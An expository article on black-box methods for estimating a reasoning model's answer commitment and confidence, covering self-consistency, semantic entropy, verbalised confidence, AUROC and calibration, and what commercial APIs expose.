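# Estimating how firmly a model's reasoning commits to an answer without access to its logits

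## What answer commitment means and how confidence scores are judged

Answer commitment is how firmly a model's reasoning has settled on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before it answers a hard question, a current model usually writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result, and perhaps starts again. The reasoning may settle on one answer partway through the trace, or it may alternate between two candidates until the last line.

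Someone who knows that a model wavered can ask again, pay for more reasoning or pass the problem to a person. The most direct evidence of wavering is the probabilities the model computes for each next token, but most users of commercial models have only black-box access, meaning they receive text without the probabilities, weights or internal activations. Researchers have looked for substitutes in the agreement between repeated samples, the model's own report of its confidence, the wording and length of a single reasoning trace, embeddings of the trace (vectors that represent its meaning), and the answers the model gives when its trace is cut short.

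### Logits, sampling and embeddings

At every step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. Their probabilities are about 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, 88% and 12% at 0.5, and 62% and 38% at 2. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

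Each token a model draws depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far (formalized in Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). One early draw can therefore change the rest of the trace, so the same question can yield different traces and different answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, sampled at the temperatures the developers recommend, which are 1.0 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for two other open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Each sample could run to 60,000 tokens, so drawing another could take a lot of compute.

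An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text, produced by a separate model so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and cosine distance is one minus that cosine:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have a distance of 1. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Xia and colleagues describe using this distance to compare one sampled response with another, and the same calculation works for a trace and a candidate answer. A short distance means only that the embedding model places the two texts near each other, which can happen even when the trace argues at length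 against the answer, because the trace is still in a sense about that answer.

### A firm answer that is wrong

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model how many times a day the two hands of a clock coincide. The correct answer is 22, because the hands meet 11 times every 12 hours. The model wrongly reasons that the minute hand passes the hour hand once an hour, writes "24" a few lines in and never revisits it. If the user stops the trace halfway and asks for an answer, the model gives 24. Nine out of ten fresh samples also end in 24. When the user asks how confident it is, the model answers 95%.

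Commitment is high in this case because the reasoning settled on an answer early and didn't change it. Confidence is a number assigned to the answer. Here the model stated 0.95 (verbalised confidence), and the share of samples that agree is 0.9 (self-consistency). Correctness depends on how clocks work, and this answer is wrong. In another run, the trace might go from 24 to 22, back to 24, and end on 22 in the last line. That answer would be correct, but the reasoning would be only weakly committed to it.

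*A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of the same gap. A model puts 95% confidence on a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease, when its limited knowledge of the field would justify a figure closer to 40%. More reasoning of the same kind may not help, because the model may lack the one fact that would lower its confidence.

"The reasoning" can mean one trace or the model's whole spread of possible traces. Suppose five of ten traces settle on 24 early and the other five settle on 22 early. Each trace is firmly committed, but the model is evenly split. Self-consistency would give 0.5, while a careful reader of any one trace would find no doubt in it. The two methods can therefore disagree about the same question even when both work correctly.

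### What logits would add

When a model answers a question immediately, its logits provide nearly everything needed to judge its confidence. A single pass through the model yields the full distribution at the position where the answer begins, so the user can read off the probabilities of "22" and "24". Xia and colleagues list several scores of this kind. Some use the probabilities of the answer's tokens directly, or average their negative logarithms. Another is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Even so, a long answer has a lower total probability than a short one simply because it multiplies more factors, and the probability of a single answer is split between "22" and "twenty-two".

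A long trace makes the reading much harder. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for a trace and $a$ for an answer. The model's overall probability of giving the answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The logits at the moment of answering show only the last factor. Once a trace has ended with "so the hands meet 24 times", the probability of "24" on the next line is close to 1, however much the reasoning wavered earlier, so the logits mostly measure how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. The quantity of interest is the whole sum, which no one can compute because there are far too many possible traces. We can only estimate it by sampling some traces and counting the answers, as self-consistency does, and this requires no logits.

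Losing access to logits therefore matters less than one might expect for estimating the overall spread of answers. Logits would help more in the middle of a trace. With them, a researcher can stop the trace at any step, append a phrase such as "the answer is" and read the next-token probabilities. Repeating this at successive steps gives a curve of commitment over the course of the reasoning, including the step where commitment rises most sharply (the commitment boundary). With text alone, each point on that curve requires a batch of samples. Both methods measure what the model would answer if it had to stop at that step, which may differ from what it would answer if it carried on.

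### What the commercial interfaces return

All of this depends on what a provider lets its customers see, and by late 2026 the large providers had blocked access to most of it.

OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) with the model's visible reply, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, while the reasoning comes back only in encrypted form. But in *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings whenever the reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none". GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do, but a model that runs without reasoning produces no reasoning trace in which to measure commitment. For Anthropic's Claude models, the log-probability field is always empty when a developer calls them through OpenAI's software, according to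 the June 2026 text of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language compatibility guide.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows the full trace. OpenAI gives customers a summary if they ask for one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's interface has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. It returns a summary written by a different model, and on the newer models it does so only if the developer requests it. Gemini's arrangement looks similar. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature that always arrives and a summary that may be empty.

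Users also cannot resume a model's reasoning from a partial trace. Anthropic rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the start of Claude's reply and the model continues it, for Claude 4.6 and all later models. On older models, prefilling never worked with thinking on. OpenAI's reasoning items are opaque, so a user cannot cut one at a chosen sentence. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also discards earlier reasoning if the user has edited the conversation before it. Anthropic runs a similar check, which on Claude Fable 5.2 covers every account. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could otherwise edit the messages before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, which others could then use to train a rival model.

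The consequences for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are as follows.

| Evidence of commitment | What the caller needs | Available? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | Log-probabilities | No |
| Agreement between samples | Several final answers | Yes, at the provider's own sampling settings |
| Stated confidence | One reply | Yes |
| Length of the trace | A token count | Yes, from the usage figures |
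| Wording of the trace | The full text | No, only the wording of a summary |
| Embeddings of the trace | The full text | No, only embeddings of a summary |
| Forced answers and free continuations | A trace that the caller can cut and resume | No |

The length of a model's reasoning can be known even when the text is hidden, because customers pay for hidden reasoning and providers have to count it. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response, and Anthropic bills for the full thinking rather than the summary.

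Summaries are a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. Anthropic promises only that they preserve the key ideas. If the trace contains "wait, maybe it's 22" and the summarising model drops that line, the summary no longer shows the hesitation. A method that counts hedges would therefore measure the summariser's style as well as the original reasoning. Asking the model to write its reasoning into the reply doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic warns that its newer models may refuse such requests, and a model that complies writes the text after its hidden reasoning has finished, so the text can't show how the model settled on its answer.

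Methods that cut reasoning short still partly work on models that let the user turn thinking off, such as Claude Opus 5 at moderate effort. An answer without thinking is in effect a forced answer at length zero. The user can compare it with the answer after full reasoning, but cannot see the answers in between. A cap on output tokens stops the reasoning early, but OpenAI warns that the model may reach the cap before producing any visible text, in which case the user pays for a partial trace they cannot read.

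Researchers avoid these limits by running open-weight models on their own machines. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the gpt-oss models expose the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI's hosted models do not. Anyone can test every method in the table on such an open-weight model, but outsiders can check whether a result carries over to a larger hosted model only for the rows marked "yes".

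### AUROC, calibration and selective prediction

Confidence scores are most often judged by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

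Take five answers. The three correct ones have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. That makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat both wrong ones, which gives four pairs in the right order. The answer at 0.6 beats 0.5 but loses to 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (Many papers multiply by 100 and would print 83.)

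A tie counts as half a pair. This matters for self-consistency because its scores take few possible values. With two samples, the score is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they do not, so many answers tie.

Calibration is a different virtue. A score is calibrated if its numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Xie and colleagues state the condition in a form that amounts to

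$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = v) = v$$

To measure how far a score departs from this, researchers often calculate the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It rewards good ranking as well as good calibration.

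AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order does not affect it. The table below shows the five scores from the example compressed into the range between 0.95 and 0.99, and then all replaced with 0.6. Three of the five answers are correct throughout, so accuracy stays at 0.60.

| Scores of the correct answers | Scores of the wrong answers | Mean score | AUROC | Brier score |
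|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The squeezed scores rank the answers exactly as well as the original ones, but a reader taking them at face value would expect 97% of the answers to be right. The flat score is perfectly calibrated on this set but does not distinguish between answers. This is why Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their comparison. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and self-consistency has coarse steps, so a calibration measure would penalise both for faults that have little to do with the information they carry.

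Bad calibration is also easier to fix than bad ranking. Given enough past answers marked right or wrong, one can group them by score and replace each score with the accuracy of its group. This technique is called histogram binning, and Xie and colleagues count it among the popular options for black-box models. Replacing scores this way can't fix a score that ranks answers no better than chance.

The main use for a good ranking is selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. In the basic scheme described by Xia and colleagues, the system replaces any answer that scores below a threshold with "I do not know". With the original five scores, a threshold of 0.75 lets through two answers, both correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 lets through four, three of them correct, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75% while coverage, the share of questions that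 get an answer, rises from 40% to 80%. The scheme works just as well with the squeezed scores if someone has used marked examples to adjust the threshold. Without marked examples, a user has to trust the scores as they stand, so calibration matters a good deal.

Published AUROC figures can be imprecise, particularly on small test sets. Del and colleagues report 66.4 for a single stated confidence on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a spread of 7.6 points either way. On a set of 1,351 mathematics questions, the spread is 1.0. These spreads come from redrawing the samples for a fixed list of questions. They leave out variation from the choice of questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

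AUROC, calibration error and selective prediction accuracy all evaluate confidence scores against correctness, so none of them tests whether a score measures commitment. If a model settles firmly on an answer to every question and is right 80% of the time, a perfect measure of commitment would give all its answers the same top score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. A low AUROC may therefore mean that the score measures commitment poorly, or that it measures commitment well and the model was firmly committed to wrong answers. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate reference for commitment, such as the answers the same model gives when someone stops its trace early or reruns it from the same point.

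## The view that agreement between samples measures commitment

If a model's reasoning has settled on an answer, repeated runs should give the same answer, whereas some should differ if the reasoning could have gone either way. A user can check this by asking the model the same question in several fresh conversations and comparing the final answers. The check works on hosted models that hide their reasoning, and it doesn't rely on the model's reports of its own confidence. Each run samples one of the model's possible reasoning traces at random, so the share of runs that end in a given answer also estimates the model's overall probability of giving it.

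Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Given the same prompt asking for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call such wrong answers confabulations, meaning that the error is arbitrary and another random seed could have produced a different answer. Repeated sampling exposes confabulations, but not errors that every sample shares.

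### Self-consistency and its sampling error

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method as a way to get better answers. They sampled 40 traces per question, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. With $m$ samples and final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

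With Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% for a single trace to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. That share is the self-consistency score:

$$c = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

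Logits would have added little to the vote. When Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the model's length-normalised probability for its trace, accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with an unweighted vote. The normalised probabilities were nearly the same for every trace.

The score's weakness is that it is coarse. Four samples allow only the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the model's true probability of giving an answer is $p$, the share observed in $m$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The table shows the effect for $p = 0.75$.

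| Samples | Standard error | Chance that every sample gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 0.07 | about 0.001% |

If a model departs from its usual answer a quarter of the time, four samples will all agree on nearly one question in three. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.05 would take 75 samples.

The score is also too high when a model is undecided, because it counts whichever answer wins. Suppose a model answers 22 half the time and 24 half the time. Four samples split evenly with probability 3/8, three to one with probability 1/2, and four to none with probability 1/8. The average score is 0.69, although each answer's true share is 0.5. One remedy is to choose the answer before counting. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, generate one answer by always taking the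 most likely token, then draw 20 random samples and record how many agree with it. If a hosted model doesn't offer this setting, the user could compare the samples with the first reply instead, leaving that reply out of the count.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. In free text it would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A small language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares two answers in both directions, with the question included as context. If each implies the other, they go into the same group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

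$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers question $x$ with meaning $c$. The entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing and $\ln k$ if $k$ meanings are equally likely. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three separate answers and 0.33 if the two that mean Paris are merged.

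Kuhn and colleagues computed the group probabilities from token probabilities, so their version requires logits. Farquhar and colleagues replaced each probability with the share of samples in the group and found that this "discrete" version performs about as well. Suppose eight answers fall into groups of 5, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the entropy is

$$0.625 \times 0.470 + 0.25 \times 1.386 + 0.125 \times 2.079 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

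When five of eight samples agree, self-consistency is 0.625 however the other three answers are split. Entropy varies with that split. It is 0.66 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural) for 5 and 3, 0.90 for 5, 2 and 1, and 1.07 for 5, 1, 1 and 1, so it also reflects whether the model has one serious rival answer or several stray ones.

Entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low. According to *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025), the error is about $-(s-1)/(2n)$ for $s$ possible answers and $n$ samples. If the three answers in the example are the only ones the model would ever give, the estimate is 0.125 nats too low on average. Rare answers missing from the sample make the error larger. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including unseen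 ones. That estimated number, used alone, could detect wrong answers better than estimates of entropy. The uncorrected count of distinct meanings did worse than semantic entropy when Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT-30B, an early open model. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the count had an AUROC of 0.79 and semantic entropy 0.83. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the figures were 0.66 and 0.77.

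Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy with ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The step that groups answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The procedure put these in separate groups and marked the model as uncertain, although the answers are compatible.

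### Graded similarity

Some answers only partly agree. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to the question of which city had Zeus as its patron. Instead of sorting answers into groups, they give every pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words across both. This is a poor measure for short numerical answers. For example, "22 times a day" and "24 times a day" contradict each other but score 0.6, because they share three of five words. Lin and colleagues got their best results with the probability that one answer implies the other, as estimated by the same kind of small model that Kuhn and colleagues used.

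They then turn the similarities into scores in several ways:

- The degree score of an answer is its average similarity to all the samples, including itself.
- The eigenvalue score treats the answers as points in a network, linked more or less strongly according to their similarity. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix describing the network (its normalised Laplacian), it computes $\sum_k \max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$, which works as a count of meanings that can take fractional values.
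- The eccentricity score uses the eigenvectors of that matrix as coordinates and measures how far each answer lies from the centre.

If the earlier split of 5, 2 and 1 has a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalue score is exactly 3. The degree score is 0.625 for each of the five answers that agree, 0.25 for each answer in the pair and 0.125 for the remaining answer. The leading answer's degree score therefore equals its self-consistency score here, but the degree score can also account for partial agreement.

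Lin and colleagues insist on a distinction between describing a question and scoring a particular answer, which the degree score also illustrates. Entropy describes the question, so it is the same 0.90 nats whether the user received the majority answer or the odd one out. A confidence score should apply to a particular answer, as the degree score does. Commitment is also to a particular answer, so the degree score better suits a user who already has a reply and wants to know how firmly the model is committed to it.

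Lin and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from LLaMA-13B on TriviaQA. Keeping only the half of the questions with the best degree scores raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%, and three samples per question were enough for much of the benefit. Their scores matched or beat logit-based semantic entropy in most settings they tried.

A similarity score is not a probability, however. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) averaged the similarities between five answers from a small Llama model. On TriviaQA, this ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.793, but the average score was 0.38 while 51% of the answers were correct.

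All these scores also depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 0 the samples are identical, so every score is useless, as Lin and colleagues point out. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5, because higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. A share of 0.9 therefore describes a model only at a given temperature. If two hosted models run at different settings chosen by their providers, a difference between their scores may be due as much to the settings as to the models.

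### The consistency hypothesis

When researchers use agreement to predict whether an answer is right, they assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, state this assumption in three versions:

- **Sim-Correct:** a correct output is more similar to the other correct outputs than an incorrect output is.
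- **Sim-Separate:** correct outputs are more similar to each other than incorrect outputs are to each other.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct output is more similar to all the other outputs, right or wrong, than an incorrect output is.

They tested these on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and text-to-SQL (translating questions into database queries). For each question they drew 30 outputs, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They used a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean similarity was higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. They then split each dataset into progressively smaller groups of questions and recorded the fraction of groups that passed the test at the 0.05 level. Smaller groups are closer to the situation of a user with only one question, but they provide less data for the test.

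The difference in means was positive for all three statements on all eight datasets. It was largest for Sim-Correct, and the support was weakest on summarisation, where good answers can differ a lot. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because a standard t-test assumes independent observations, and the 435 pairs come from only 30 outputs, each of which appears in 29 pairs.

For questions with one short correct answer, two of the statements can hardly fail, because correct outputs are identical and no other outputs can be more similar to each other. Sim-Any can fail more easily. Suppose eight samples fall into groups of 5, 2 and 1 by answer, and the five are right. A correct output then has an average similarity of 0.57 to the other seven samples, and an incorrect one averages 0.10. If the pair is right instead, the figures are 0.14 and 0.48, so Sim-Any is false for that question.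 Sim-Any is also the only one of the three that a user can apply, since the other two require knowing which outputs are correct.

The method Xiao and colleagues build on Sim-Any uses an output's average similarity to the other outputs as its confidence. With an arithmetic mean, this is in effect the degree score. They also try geometric and harmonic means, which fall further when a few of the other outputs disagree strongly. On CoQA, the AUROC was 0.82 with the arithmetic mean and 0.85 with either alternative. On Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset, it was 0.74 with the arithmetic mean and 0.76 with either alternative, and on TriviaQA it was 0.80 with all three. The average log-probability of the tokens, which requires logits, scored 0.75 on CoQA, 0.62 on Spider and 0.74 on TriviaQA.

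Xiao and colleagues also list the eccentricity score as a baseline, with AUROCs of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.20. Values that far below 0.5 mean that the score ranks answers well but in reverse order, so its sign was probably flipped. Correcting the sign gives 0.82, 0.69 and 0.80, which removes most of the apparent advantage over that baseline.

### Answer instability in commercial models

Much of this evidence comes from small or old open models. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested four commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 50 problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 30 instructions of their own that set a rule for the output, such as listing three colours in a given format. For each of the 520 prompt-model pairs, they drew five samples at a temperature of 0.7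 and computed the entropy of the final answers, which they call answer instability.

The majority answer was wrong in 9.5% of the 421 cases where all five samples agreed, and in 61.6% of the 99 cases where at least one differed. Answering only when all five agreed would have kept 81% of the questions and raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%. The AUROC was 0.80 for Sonnet, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Haiku and 0.64 for GPT-4o (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.77).

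The results by task are less encouraging for reasoning. The AUROC was 0.96 for the rule-following prompts, but 0.68 for GSM8K and 0.66 for MMLU. On the rule-following prompts, the researchers' software reduced each reply to "rule satisfied" or "rule not satisfied" before measuring variation. The score therefore measured variation in correctness itself, and a user who has such a checker doesn't need a confidence score. These prompts account for 30 of the 101 errors, 10 from each model except GPT-4o, which made none on them and also has the lowest AUROC. On GSM8K, the published accuracies imply only 12 errors in 200 cases, too few to estimate an AUROC precisely. The main runs also didn't use chain-of-thought prompting.

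Arana and colleagues conclude that grouping answers by meaning adds nothing measurable to answer instability on tasks like these. But they grouped answers by exact match after tidying the format, and they acknowledge that this makes the two measures functionally equivalent here. The comparison therefore does not test whether grouping by meaning helps with free text.

Five samples can also all agree when the model is only weakly committed to an answer. A model that gives its most common answer only 55% of the time will still give it five times in a row on about one question in twenty.

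### The cost of sampling and when to stop

One objection to measuring agreement is the compute it requires. Xia and colleagues note that almost all of this compute goes to running the model repeatedly, since comparing the answers takes little. A reasoning model generates a full trace on each run, so eight samples take about eight times as much compute as one.

The usual reply is to stop sampling once the result is clear. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) draws one sample at a time and checks after each whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) gives the rule. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the leader's true share of the votes between them follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$, assuming that all shares were equally likely beforehand. Sampling stops when the probability that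 this share exceeds one half passes a threshold. The probability is 0.94 after three votes to none and 0.97 after four to none, so at a threshold of 0.95, a question needs four samples if every sample gives the same answer. A count of 5, 2 and 1 gives 0.86, so sampling continues.

Other stopping rules use different tests. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) draws samples in small batches and stops at the first batch in which all the answers agree. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses prior information instead of assuming that all shares are equally likely. The main method in *BARS* (2026) works to a fixed budget and can decline to name a majority, but the paper also describes a stopping rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate. This rule's error guarantee holds no matter how often one checks the count. An ordinary confidence interval lacks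 that guarantee because each extra check adds another chance to stop when an answer is ahead only by luck.

These rules establish which answer is in the lead, but measuring commitment also requires knowing by how much, and for that they save fewer samples than they seem to. Four votes to none is good evidence that the leader's share is above 0.5, but it can't distinguish a share of 0.7 from one of 0.99. Stopping at the first sign of agreement also inflates apparent commitment. If a model is evenly split between two answers and the user draws up to ten batches of four, there is a 74% chance that at least one batch is unanimous. To estimate the share itself, it is better to fix the number of samples in advance, or at least to use a rule that states a margin.

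Two other replies try to reduce the number of samples needed. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* has the model solve the problem once in words and once as a computer program, and treats agreement between the two as very strong evidence. This seems reasonable, since a slip in a verbal argument is less likely to recur in code, but it suits only problems that a program can solve. Ni and colleagues train a small add-on to predict the self-consistency score from the question alone, which removes the need for repeated sampling. After further training on 1,000 examples marked right or wrong, it predicted accuracy about 98% as well as they managed with more than 560,000 such examples. However, the add-on reads the model's internal states, so an outsider can't build it for a hosted model.

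A provider could run the sampling and the stopping rule on its own servers, but *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider could then generate extra answers and charge for them while making each one look necessary under the rule. Users avoid this if they send the repeated requests themselves.

### What the final answers leave out

The other main objection is that final answers don't show how each trace reached them. Eight traces that reach 22 in the second line and stay there get a score of 1, as do eight traces that switch between 22 and 24 and end on 22 in the last line.

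A defender can reply that hesitation matters only if it could change the outcome. If a trace is balanced between 22 and 24 near the end, small random differences should lead some samples to 22 and others to 24. If the traces waver every time but always end on 22, the model is firmly disposed to answer 22, and the wavering may just be a habit of double-checking. This reply is convincing for a user who wants to know what the model would answer if asked again.

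This view is less convincing for someone asking when the reasoning settled, or whether it would be safe to stop it early. Two models with identical answer shares can differ completely on both points. Some methods therefore use the reasoning traces as well. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) mentions work by Wan and colleagues that evaluates both answers and reasoning paths to decide whether to stop, and *BARS* describes a rule called MARS that learns how likely each unfinished trace is to switch its answer. MARS needs access to partial traces, which the large hosted models do not provide.

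## The view that the model can report its own commitment

Sampling shows which answers traces end with. A model's own report could also reflect how a trace reached its answer, because everything the model wrote is still in its context when it states its confidence. If the trace went from 22 to 24 and back to 22, the context contains both candidates and the arguments for each. Asking the model once might therefore reveal what an outsider would need many samples to learn, using only a few extra tokens. This matters most with hosted models, where the user can't read the trace but the model can still draw on it when it replies.

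The usual prompts ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model's reply measures commitment only to the extent that the model bases it on how settled its reasoning was.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. A prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" and forbids any explanation. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1. They also asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, so that the model had to consider rival answers before settling on a number.

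Other prompts offer labelled classes. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used ten, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". If the labels come without ranges, each needs a value. Tian and colleagues took values from a survey of 123 people. They also tried setting each phrase's value to how often the model was right when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. This second method requires questions with known answers, but it corrects for a model that uses "likely" more freely than people do.

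The timing of the question determines what the model can draw on.

| When the model states its confidence | What it can draw on |
|---|---|
| In the same reply as the answer | The question, the trace and the answer |
| In a second turn of the same conversation | The question, the answer and, if the software keeps it, the trace |
| In a new conversation that shows only the answer | The question and the answer |
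| In a new conversation that also shows the trace | The question, the trace and the answer |

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried showing the model only its answer in a new conversation, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a similar separate pass, with ten labelled classes, in experiments on when models decline to answer. Without the trace, the model must judge the answer much as any other model would, which removes the main advantage of asking it. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, instead gave the trace to a fresh copy of the model to reassess the answer. An outsider can do this only with a model that shows its full trace.

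### What reasoning models changed

Early chat models provide mixed evidence for this view. Tian and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.068 on TriviaQA when the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT stated a probability for its answers, compared with 0.140 when they used the share of ten samples that agreed as the confidence estimate. Asking for a chain of thought first didn't help.

Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an average AUROC of only 0.627 across eight datasets. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, but its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

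Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. (Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have figures identical to each other in both main results tables, so a copying error has probably counted some results twice.) Calibration sometimes improved much more than ranking did. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was only slightly higher, at 0.782 against 0.769.

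Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found bigger gains in ranking on hard mathematics. On AIME problems, the AUROC was 0.695 for the Qwen2.5-32B chat model, 0.813 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 0.928 for Skywork-32B, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. The chat model's figure is imprecise because it got only about 29 of 300 attempts right. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, all three models had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.62. The reasoning models also rarely admitted ignorance. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, the chat model declined to answer 2,492 times, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 76 times and Skywork-32B 63 times.

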